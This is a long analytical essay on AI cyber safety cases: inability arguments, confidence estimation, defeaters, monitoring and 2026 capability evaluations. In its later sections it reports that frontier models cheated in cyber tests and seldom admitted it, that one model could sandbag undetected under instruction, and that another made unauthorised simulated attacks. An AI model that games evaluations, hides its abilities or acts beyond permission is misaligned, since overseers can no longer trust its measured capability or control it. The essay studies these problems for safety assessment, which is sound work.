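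A developer can partly check the inference that a model which fails easy tasks will also fail hard ones by running the hard tasks too. Automated tests make this fairly easy, and the template's discovery tasks already range from known weaknesses to new ones. If the model fails at every level of difficulty, the inference has some support. If it solves a few hard tasks while failing many easy ones, the developer should stop using the inference for that model.

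These uncertainties matter more for a more capable model. When a model scores far below the threshold, the conclusion would hold even if the tasks were somewhat unrepresentative and the threshold somewhat wrong. AISI's researchers therefore expect confidence in the argument to fall as scores approach the threshold, even though the model still passes.

### Watching for novel attacks

The claim about novel attacks has no test behind it. The developer instead promises to watch for them and respond. Goemans and colleagues ask for three kinds of evidence:

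- that the developer monitors how people use the model and what attackers are doing in general, probably with help from governments and specialist companies
- that it will revise the safety case if it finds a new danger
- that it can take the model offline quickly in an emergency.

The paper adds that this might fail because an attack could do its damage before anyone responds, or because a company that earns money from a model has strong reasons to keep it running. It leaves these problems to whoever writes a full safety case, and points out that earlier language models had not led to any novel attacks.

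Barrett and colleagues tried to complete this part of the argument. In their version, which they present only as an illustration, the developer claims it could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Detection and shutdown take up to one day each, which leaves five days to revise the safety case. The side-claim is that each step begins as soon as the previous one ends. The developer then argues that no earlier novel attack caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection, so one that uses AI won't either.

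Writing out the steps makes the weak ones easy to find. Attackers try to stay hidden, and sometimes exploit a weakness for a long time before anyone notices. An attack that costs $50 million a day would cost $350 million if the developer stopped it after a week. If nobody noticed for three months, it would cost about $4.5 billion before the developer's week to stop it had begun. Barrett and colleagues also doubt that a successful rehearsal of the shutdown shows what managers would do under real commercial pressure. Operators of neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil while the Piper Alpha platform burned.

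The comparison with earlier attacks is also weak, because none of them used the AI abilities the claim is about. The CrowdStrike failure, though not an attack, shows that one mistake in widely used software can very quickly cost more than $1 billion. Taking a model offline also does not undo what it has already helped someone do, since an attacker who used it to develop a new method still has that method.

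The developer monitors for novel attacks because it can't predict them, but for the same reason it can't be sure that its monitoring would recognise one. Under the method that Barrett and colleagues follow, the developer must estimate any remaining risk before accepting it, and it can't estimate the harm from an attack that nobody can describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand such an attack and recover. That may be sensible, but an AI company has little control over how well a hospital, for example, would recover.

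### Evidence without an argument

Feakins and colleagues object that the template's diagram connects the claim "The AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks" directly to evidence, with no argument in between. They think this omits a core part of safety case notation, the argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Goemans and colleagues could reply that the notations allow steps to be left out. The argument box is optional in CAE, and Adelard describes a similar rule for GSN, in which a goal can rest directly on evidence without a strategy. The accompanying text also gives the reasoning, which is that the developer will notice new attacks, reassess the risk and withdraw the model if necessary. And because this is a template, a developer who uses it could add the missing steps.

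This is a reasonable defence of the notation, but the exception is for steps that are straightforward or familiar to the reader, and this one is neither. The emergency procedure document shows that the developer has a plan for taking the model offline, but it does not show that the model poses no risk. Bloomfield and Rushby would require separate claims for what the evidence is and what it means, and here the second claim would need most of the justification. The assumptions about seven days and $1 billion appeared only when Barrett and colleagues tried to supply the missing steps.

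The simplest fix is to make a weaker claim about novel attacks. Monitoring can't show that a model poses no risk of them, but it might show that the developer would notice and stop one before it did unacceptable harm. The developer could test parts of that claim, for example by staging mock attacks without telling the monitoring team and measuring how long the team takes to find them. The weaker claim would also make it obvious that, for novel attacks, the template already relies on a control argument rather than an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues define a safeguard as any technical or social mechanism for preventing or managing harm, which includes monitoring and emergency shutdown.

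## How confident can anyone be in such an argument, and for how long?

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their cyber template treats each claim as either true or false, although they expect real developers to be surer of some claims than of others. They suggest giving every claim a probability and working out what those probabilities imply for the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues tried this on part of the cyber argument in February 2025, and doubted afterwards that anyone could trust the final number.

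### How small doubts add up

Imagine a safety case that needs ten claims to be true, whose author is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

or 60%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the author would have to be about 99.5% sure of every claim.

Claims in a real safety case are rarely independent. If one careless team did all the work, a mistake in one claim makes mistakes in the others more likely. Suppose the author is 95% sure of each of ten claims. At one extreme, the claims are either all true or all false, and the author can be 95% sure of the whole argument. At the other extreme, no two claims are ever false at once, so the ten 5% chances of error add up to 50% and the author can be only 50% sure. An author who doesn't know how the claims are related knows only that the right level of confidence lies between 50%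 and 95%.

Ten claims is a realistic number. The cyber template has eleven that are not broken down into further claims, even when a developer considers only one attacker, one set of tasks and one kind of test.

These percentages are the chance that the argument holds, not the chance that the model is harmless. If the testers chose poor tasks, the argument fails, but the model may still be harmless. If the argument has a 60% chance of holding, and the model would be harmless in 80% of the cases where it doesn't hold, the chance that the model is harmless is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. But the extra 32 percentage points come from the author's general opinion of the model, which nothing in the safety case supports.

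Doubt about the argument also limits how small a risk a developer can credibly claim. A developer might argue that the yearly chance of a major AI-assisted attack is 1 in 10,000, and be 95% sure of the argument. If the chance is really 1 in 100 when the argument is wrong, the overall figure is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006,

six times the claimed risk. Most of that comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument.

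### The Assurance 2.0 method

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, requires the author to settle the logic of a safety case before putting any numbers on it, because arithmetic can't reveal a missing claim. The author first builds the positive case, in which the lower claims and side-claims should together guarantee the higher claim wherever possible.

Evidence can't guarantee a claim in this way, so the author has to weigh it. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby offer is

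log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ],

which compares the probability of the claim with the evidence to its probability without it. A company might be 90% sure that its model is harmless before testing and 91% sure afterwards. The 91% sounds reassuring, but the tests contributed almost none of it. A second piece of evidence adds most when it is different in kind from the first. If a developer already watches criminal chat groups for signs of new attacks, reports from companies' security teams will help only to the extent that they contain attacks the chat groups don't mention.

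The author and reviewers then search for defeaters, which are objections that a claim is false, that its evidence is doubtful, or that the evidence doesn't support the claim. Until someone refutes the defeater or reduces it to a minor doubt, the claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. A single unresolved objection to the monitoring plan therefore leaves the conclusion about cyber risk unsupported.

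Finally, someone decides whether to accept the risk from the minor doubts that remain. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the decision.

### Numbers for one part of the cyber case

Barrett and colleagues applied the method to their seven-day plan for detecting a novel attack and taking the model offline. They invented a probability for each element:

| Step | Evidence establishes the claim | Side-claim about the evidence is true | Both |
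|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Take the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The seventh element is the side-claim that no time passes between the steps, at 0.8. Multiplying everything gives

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

Assurance 2.0 also has a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. This gives a lower limit on confidence that holds however the claims are related. Here the seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the result is below zero, which Barrett and colleagues round up to zero.

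To reach 95% confidence by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven elements. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult, because some of the claims are predictions about how people will act, such as whether executives would shut down a model that earns money. The seven elements are also a small part of the full safety case, and 95% may be too low for a serious danger.

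Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because splitting one vague claim into five precise ones makes the argument easier to check but adds four more claims that can be doubted. Bloomfield and Rushby let the argument's author raise the result by hand to compensate, which brings back some of the subjective judgement that the calculation was meant to limit.

More elaborate techniques, such as Bayesian networks, can represent claims that depend on each other. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Graydon and Holloway, who found that such techniques sometimes gave implausible results and that their inventors usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view.

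The numbers are more useful for comparisons. One defeater in the example is that past attackers stayed hidden for weeks. Refuting it might raise the first probability from 0.6 to 0.85, and the overall result from 17% to 25%. Refuting the objection that managers might ignore the shutdown plan would raise the overall result only to 20%. The developer should therefore probably work on detection first, even if it believes none of the percentages.

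Barrett and colleagues score defeaters, or objections to the argument, to decide which to investigate first. They add the probability that the defeater is right to the confidence gained by refuting it, then divide by the effort required. Adding the first two is questionable because an objection that is very likely right but trivial gets a high score. Multiplying them would avoid this, although in the example both methods put detection first.

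### How to look for defeaters

A team that writes a safety case for its own employer's model argues for one side, much like a defence lawyer. Barrett and colleagues accept this, and want other people to argue against it. The team first challenges its own work, for instance by imagining that the safety case has failed and asking why. Colleagues who did not help to write it then look for more problems, followed by outsiders, and the team repairs the argument after each round. An outside review of a missile defence system once found a risk of accidental launch, and one of the reviewers said they found it partly because they were not set on confirming that the system was safe.

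The comparison with a court is limited because a judge makes sure that both sides get a hearing, while an AI company can usually decide how much time and information its critics get.

Barrett and colleagues also provide a checklist of defeaters for cyber inability arguments. These are four of its entries:

| Possible problem | Question for the author | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | Do key terms keep the same meaning throughout? | "Uplift" has a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than lower down |
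| Unknown attackers' abilities | Could attackers have better methods than the author assumes? | A sophisticated group uses AI tools that it has never disclosed |
| Conflicting safety cases | Do separate safety cases make compatible assumptions? | The case for the AI model conflicts with the case for the infrastructure it might affect |
| Overconfidence | Has the author compared the tests with independent ones? | Similar tests elsewhere failed to draw out a model's full ability |

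An author can act on these questions, but others are too broad to help much, such as whether the developer has mitigated "Black Swan" events, which are hard to foresee. Someone in a hurry could answer yes without having done anything to mitigate them.

### Making expert judgement repeatable

Most of the probabilities in a safety case have to come from expert judgement, and another group of experts might give different ones. The Delphi method is a standard way to make the process more orderly. Experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds.

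Barrett and colleagues had no human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now badly out of date. They gave the copies 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. They ran up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies that changed their answers less between rounds.

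They first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the panel's answers were also less extreme, and a forecaster who answers 40% to every question is perfectly calibrated if 40 of the 100 events happen.

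The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. It gave 71% for harm arriving faster than the developer's response, 67% for companies' reluctance to shut a model down, and 73% for attackers having better training data. Seven of the eight estimates were between 62% and 73%, and the other was 19%, for a model that resists fine-tuning. On these estimates, the chance that none of the defeaters holds is at most 27%, however closely they are related, because the most likely one has a 73% chance of holding. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to remove or reduce most of these problems before relying on a real safety case.

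Across ten runs of the procedure, the standard deviation for each defeater was between 4 and 7 points. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but not necessarily accurate, because fifty copies of one model have the same training and can all make the same mistake. The answers to seven quite different objections were also similar, as one would expect from a model that rates anything plausible as "fairly likely".

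A later comparison with human experts supports this worry. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used panels of human and simulated experts to estimate the risk from AI in a ransomware scenario. The simulated experts disagreed with each other less than the human experts did, and may have underestimated the risk overall. The human experts' risk estimates rose steadily with the difficulty of the tasks the AI could solve. The simulated experts' estimates sometimes implied that a model able to solve a harder task was less dangerous, which is hard to believe.

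*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants considered human specialists the most valid source of estimates, but a scarce one. They saw simulated experts as a possible supplement or replacement, provided they were used in a structured process. Barrett and colleagues likewise expect people to make the estimates for now, alone or with help from AI. Whoever makes them, Barrett and colleagues want the procedure to be explicit enough for a third party to repeat, with every manual adjustment justified.

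Developers could also put the probability inside the claim. A developer would claim that the chance of harm above a stated number of dollars or lives is no more than a stated percentage, rather than that a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The developer may be able to support this weaker claim with more confidence, but would also need a way to get from test scores to risk, which Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 could not be done reliably. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes an attempt in which the same group of experts estimates every quantity in a model of an attack. The experts investigate and discuss each quantity, estimate it, and then combine their answers.

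### What a decision-maker can rely on

Barrett and colleagues conclude that calculated confidence in a complete cyber case could easily fall to zero. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that such figures are useful for comparing arguments but not as absolute values. They think a more realistic goal is for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks and the work done to reduce them. They still recommend the method, because searching for weak points improves the safety case even when the final number is worthless. They also call for common guidelines on assessing confidence, since they knew of none for frontier AI.

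An executive who has to approve a release may have only an hour to read and little technical background. One proposal for such readers is a single diagram with separate ratings for the evidence, the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence. Separate ratings make sense because a single score would let a long test report make up for a missing step in the reasoning.

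Researchers who tried the method on other cases also had trouble quantifying confidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives verbal ratings because the reviewers considered the probabilities too subjective and the pieces of evidence too closely related to combine. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's test tasks. The safety case needed to show that the model lacked such stealth in real use, and they found only weak support for that claim. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence valued the exercise but said its results were "not directly useful". The team did not assess overall confidence because too many defeaters were unresolved.

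*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) came to the same result with a later worked example, the RobotCorp safety case, which was "still too immature" for an assessment of confidence, partly because nobody had yet gathered the evidence for its new arguments about control. So far, the method has been better at showing that a safety case isn't ready than at measuring confidence in one that is.

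### When a safety case expires

A British nuclear operator reviews its whole safety case at least every ten years. An AI developer can't wait that long, because attackers can get more out of a model after its release even if the model doesn't change. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers still had to work out when and how developers should update their safety cases.

Google DeepMind intended its stealth argument to cover immediate successors to the tested models for about four months, but did not tie that period to anything measurable. The outside reviewers' more basic concern was that the company would spend those months trying to improve some of the abilities that, according to the argument, the models lacked, because planning and awareness of its situation make a model more useful. The cyber argument has the same problem, since a model that gets better at finding bugs for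 programmers also gets better at finding them for attackers.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) uses the cyber template to show how a developer could keep a safety case up to date. The developer attaches measurable indicators to individual claims, and an indicator that crosses a set level triggers a review. Software helps check that the claims and evidence are still consistent.

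In the previous section's invented example, the model solved 20% of the practice tasks and the apprentices 30%. The developer could track the best score that anyone achieves with a similar model and review the claim if that score reaches 25%. If a new study puts the apprentices' average at 22%, software could find every claim that still relies on the old figure, but people would have to judge whether the practice tasks still resemble real attacks.

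Different changes threaten different parts of the template:

| Change | Claim that it puts in doubt first | What the developer could watch |
|---|---|---|
| Better tools for building AI agents | The testers made enough effort to draw out the model's ability | Scores of similar models in public rankings |
| An attack method that nobody has seen before | The system poses no risk of novel attacks | Warnings from governments and security companies |
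| The same method once it is well known | The developer examined the right attackers, methods and targets | New research on how attackers work |
| Cheaper computing | The testers made enough effort, given what the attacker can afford | The price of one attempt at a task |

Goemans and colleagues already ask developers to watch for new tools and new attacks. They don't mention falling computing prices, but they give each type of attacker a budget in dollars, so a lower price lets the same attacker do more. Take an attacker with $1,000 and a model that succeeds in 2% of independent attempts. At $50 an attempt, the attacker can afford 20, and the chance of at least one success is

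1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

If the price of an attempt falls to $10, the attacker can afford 100 attempts and the chance of success rises to 87%. A test that allowed 20 attempts would no longer represent this attacker, even though the model has not changed.

Adding indicators to a safety case does not always improve safety. If a developer has 20 independent indicators and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, it can expect at least one false alarm in about 64% of months. Its staff may start to ignore the alarms, or raise the thresholds that trigger them until real problems go unnoticed.

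Indicators also cover only changes someone thought of in advance. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) therefore calls for a new assessment at regular intervals, as well as after major changes and unexpected risks. Regular assessments give people a chance to question the list of indicators.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also want to link claims to live measurements. One tool would update the safety case after each round of design or testing, another would help outside assessors check it, and a registry would store approved versions so that auditors could trace changes. They point out that many organisations build products on another company's model, which may change without notice, so the safety case can describe a system that no longer exists. Their example is a government system for evaluating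 tenders, which provides little evidence about whether indicators would reveal a rise in cyber risk soon enough.

Someone must also have a duty to act on an alert. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy under which safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and notes that the policy could give more detail on what would make an update necessary. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) has a firmer rule that requires the developer to respond before the estimated risk passes a fixed threshold.

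To follow such a rule, the developer has to set the alert low enough to leave time for a response. Suppose new tools raise the scores of similar models by one point a week, and new tests and a revised safety case take ten weeks. Since the apprentices are at 30%, an alert at 25% would come five weeks too late. The developer would have to set it at 20%, the invented model's original score, so the safety case would be due for review on the day of release.

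## Does the argument still hold for the models of 2026?

The argument no longer holds for the strongest models. Under AISI's cyber template, the developer has to show that a model scores no higher than a Cybersecurity Apprentice, and by the spring of 2026 leading models had clearly exceeded that level in AISI's own tests. Weaker models can still meet this requirement, but developers need to test them with much larger computing budgets than standard tests allow.

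### Apprentice-level tasks

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from less than 9% in late 2023 to an average of 50% two years later. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which normally requires more than ten years of human experience. The government says in its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) that such findings can help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", which is also the purpose of a safety case.

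A score of 50% did not prove that models had passed the template's threshold. The template compares a model's score with the average score of real apprentices on the same tasks, whereas AISI's levels describe how much experience a task normally requires. Real apprentices might solve more than half of the apprentice-level tasks. But a developer could no longer claim that its best model was far below real apprentices.

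The 2026 results are much clearer. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April, found that Anthropic's new model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. UC Today, a trade publication, cites AISI as saying that the model's success rate on apprentice-level tasks was above 85%, similar to the rates for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 tasks: 18 for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. As a rough human comparison, an ideal apprentice who solved every task at the first two levels and none at the other two would score 43 out of 70, or 61%. A model that solves 73% of the expert tasks, and does at least as well on the easier ones, scores at least 73% overall, well above that apprentice.

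### Two simulated networks

Each practice task tests one skill, but an intruder has to combine many, so AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished in 3 of 10.

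Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. The 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate is 11% to 60% for a model that succeeded 3 times out of 10, and 31% to 83% for one that succeeded 6 times. The exact rate matters less for an inability argument, because the developer has to show that the model can't complete the attack, and a single success disproves that.

The other network, "Cooling Tower", includes operational technology, the computers that control industrial machinery, so it is closer to the template's example of an attack on critical national infrastructure. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but that failure is weak evidence about the industrial part of the network because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part. The newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer who had filed the April result as evidence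 of inability would have had to withdraw it within weeks.

Neither network is defended like a well-run company's. Nobody is watching for intruders, there is no defensive software, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI plans to build networks with active defences to find out. It also tested the model alone, so the results don't directly measure how much a data analyst would gain from using it.

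However, the template's claim covers "any realistic setting". Some real networks are weakly defended, and a user needs far less knowledge if the model can take one over by itself. The developer would at least need a new study of real users before claiming that the model gives non-experts no uplift.

### How quickly the tasks get longer

AISI also tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would take. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

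In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the first rate would nearly triple the length of the tasks models can handle, and the second would increase it nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI does not yet know whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

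Other measurements are broadly similar. METR's data on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and estimated 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

The estimates for the newest models are the least certain, because AISI is running out of difficult tasks. Only six tasks in its set take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test gives only a lower limit on its ability.

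### What a larger budget reveals

AISI limited those tests to 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and they account for most of the cost of running it. A low limit makes results comparable over time, but it can understate what models are able to do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Models solved about 8% of AISI's practice tasks only when allowed at least 10 million tokens, and none finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million.

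This problem is fairly new. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber capability, explained that a larger token budget used to make little difference, because many models lost track of long tasks or couldn't recover from mistakes. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a fixed limit understates their capability by more. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months, though the 60% and 4.7-month estimates cover different sets of models.

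The software around a model also affects its score. In 2025, AISI spent two weeks improving this software for one leading model, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. That is almost as large as the gap in the earlier invented example, where the model solved 20% of the tasks and the apprentices solved 30%.

All this bears on the template's claim that testers made enough effort. AISI paid about $85 for a 100-million-token attempt at one of its simulated networks with Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens cost about $2, but the template's Technical Non-Expert can spend up to $1,000 on one operation, enough for eleven full attempts. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 98%.

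AISI chose its limit to compare models rather than to imitate an attacker. If a developer used the same limit in a safety case, the test would show only what an attacker could do with the model for $2.

The budget also affects the threshold claim. If apprentices may work on a task for hours while the model has to stop after $2, the comparison makes the model look safer than it is. AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores against budgets, and treats a score that is still rising when the test stops as a lower limit on the model's ability. An inability argument needs an upper limit, so the developer would have to show that the curve has flattened, or that it stays below the apprentices' score up to the largest budget the attacker could afford.

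### Cheating

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model checked tried to cheat in AISI's cyber tests. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks its rules, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because AISI's automated monitor can miss cases. AISI found no clear sign that more capable models cheat more often.

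Successful cheating raises a model's score, so the model may appear to have a skill it lacks. In an inability argument, this error is on the side of caution, since it would lead the developer to fail a harmless model rather than pass a dangerous one. AISI also reads the transcripts behind its published capability results, and as far as it knows, successful cheating has not inflated any of them.

Correcting for cheating can cause the opposite error and understate what a model can do. Suppose the invented model honestly solved 40 of 200 tasks and cheated on another 24. If the testers count those 24 as failures, the model scores 20%. If they leave them out, it scores 40 out of 176, or 23%. But if the model could have solved all 24 honestly, its real score would be 32%, which is above the apprentices' 30%. That last possibility is extreme, but the safety case needs a rule for runs where the model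 cheated, and the safest is probably to repeat them after closing the shortcut.

The comparison with apprentices needs similar care. If the people kept to the rules and the model didn't, the two scores measure different things.

The finding also makes it harder to show that a model did not hide its ability, which is known as sandbagging. When AISI asked models about their behaviour, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Testers would look for evidence of sandbagging in the same two places, a model's answers about its behaviour and its written reasoning.

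Goemans and colleagues' judgement that models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging no longer holds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's newest model, when pushed by testers, could underperform on a test without the monitors noticing. The model was acting under instruction, though, and in December 2025 AISI had not yet seen any model sandbag of its own accord. A safety case for a model like Astra would have to rest on the lack of evidence that models sandbag unprompted, which is weaker than showing that the model can't sandbag.

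### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real and critical systems, without human help.
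- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's explanation of the decision matches the first condition. Its specialists gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the specialists then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra broke through the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

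Irregular's results, which OpenAI included in the system card, are more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", but outsiders can't yet tell because OpenAI has, with good reason, withheld the names and settings of the products it tested. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* still concludes that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems.

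OpenAI and Irregular ran these tests in isolated settings. Real software is a harder target than AISI's simulated networks, but breaking into a browser in a laboratory is different from attacking a company whose security staff are trying to stop the attack. Irregular also measured evasion, which should matter a great deal against such a company, and found almost no progress, with success rates of 52% for Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

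The doubt about hardened targets could matter for OpenAI's classification, but an inability argument would still fail. The template's threshold is an amateur's score on practice tasks, and OpenAI has retired its internal capture-the-flag tests because models had become too good at them. OpenAI justified releasing Astra by pointing to its safeguards.

On 28 September, AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This result concerns a separate risk, that the model acts without permission, which the cyber template leaves to other parts of a safety case.

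### Which claims survive

In this section, "the strongest models" means those at the level of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Astra. "A weaker model" means one that scores well below apprentices even with a generous budget.

| Claim in the template | Strongest models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores no higher than an apprentice | Almost certainly false | Usable |
| The testers drew out its full capability | Not established, since scores still rise with the budget | Usable if the tests match the attacker's budget and the developer has a rule for cheating |
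| The model did not hide its ability | Depends on the model not trying, because detection is unreliable | Usable, with extra training as a check |
| The practice tasks and threshold are adequate | Many tasks are too easy to measure these models | Usable, with a wide margin |
| A model that fails easy attacks will fail hard ones | Irrelevant, because these models pass the easy ones | Usable if the developer also runs hard tasks |
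| The model gives non-experts no uplift, even without safeguards | Unsupported, and probably false for weakly defended networks | Usable if the claims above hold |
| The model poses no risk of novel attacks | Too strong, since monitoring can't establish it | The same |

The inference that a model that fails at easy attacks will also fail at hard ones should be doubted more than it was in 2024. AISI has found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set. If a generally better model can do worse on some tasks, a model's failure on a few easy tasks is poor evidence that it will fail on the others.

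The AI Security Institute expected that a developer who argues from safeguards instead of inability would still need to claim that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally. The results for Mythos Preview and Astra make that claim harder to support too.

### How long a case lasts

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model it had tested on cyber tasks, did as well on the practice tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI has few simulated networks, so it considers the second comparison weaker evidence. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months.

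The inability argument probably no longer holds for the leading open-weight models either. GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, and Opus 4.6 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on apprentice-level tasks. AISI's testers met little resistance from the open-weight models' safeguards, which users can often remove anyway.

If the lag of four to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. A preliminary assessment by AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, found that the newer open-weight model Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American closed models.

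For a company that develops open-weight models close behind the frontier, the lag is a warning period. Once the best closed models pass a threshold, the company has perhaps four to seven months before its own next model passes it too. If the safety case for that model turns out to be mistaken, the company can't fix the mistake by withdrawing the model after release.

A company with a weak model can find the argument easier to make when stronger models are widely available. An attacker who can already download GLM-5.2 gains little from a model that is worse at everything, so the weaker model adds little risk. But if every company reasoned this way about models slightly behind the best available one, each could call its own contribution negligible while the total risk kept rising.

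Doubling times give a rough idea of when a successor will need a new kind of argument. Suppose the threshold corresponds to tasks that take an expert an hour, and a company's current model has a time horizon of 16 minutes. If its models improve at the frontier rate of 4.7 months per doubling, one will reach an hour in about nine months. At eight months per doubling, it would take about 15 months.

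The safety case for the current model could fail sooner, without any new model. When AISI raised one recent model's budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the model's time horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

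## What can be argued once a model is capable of harm?

A developer whose model is too capable for an inability argument has to show that something else prevents the harm. When the AI Security Institute published its cyber template in 2024, it expected the argument to change as models improved:

| Capability | The danger | What the developer has to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model can't give anyone much help | Inability |
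| Medium | People could misuse the model | Safeguards stop them, and the model can't cause the harm by itself |
| High | The model may hide its abilities in tests or work against the safeguards | Still a research question in 2024 |

Clymer and colleagues describe four types of argument. The middle row is mainly a control argument, while the bottom row could use control, trustworthiness or deference. Google DeepMind plans a similar first step in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), moving from an inability case to one based on protective measures once a model has dangerous capabilities.

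Even with safeguards against criminals, a developer still needs an inability claim, because those safeguards do little to stop a model from attacking someone on its own initiative.

### A safety case built on safeguards

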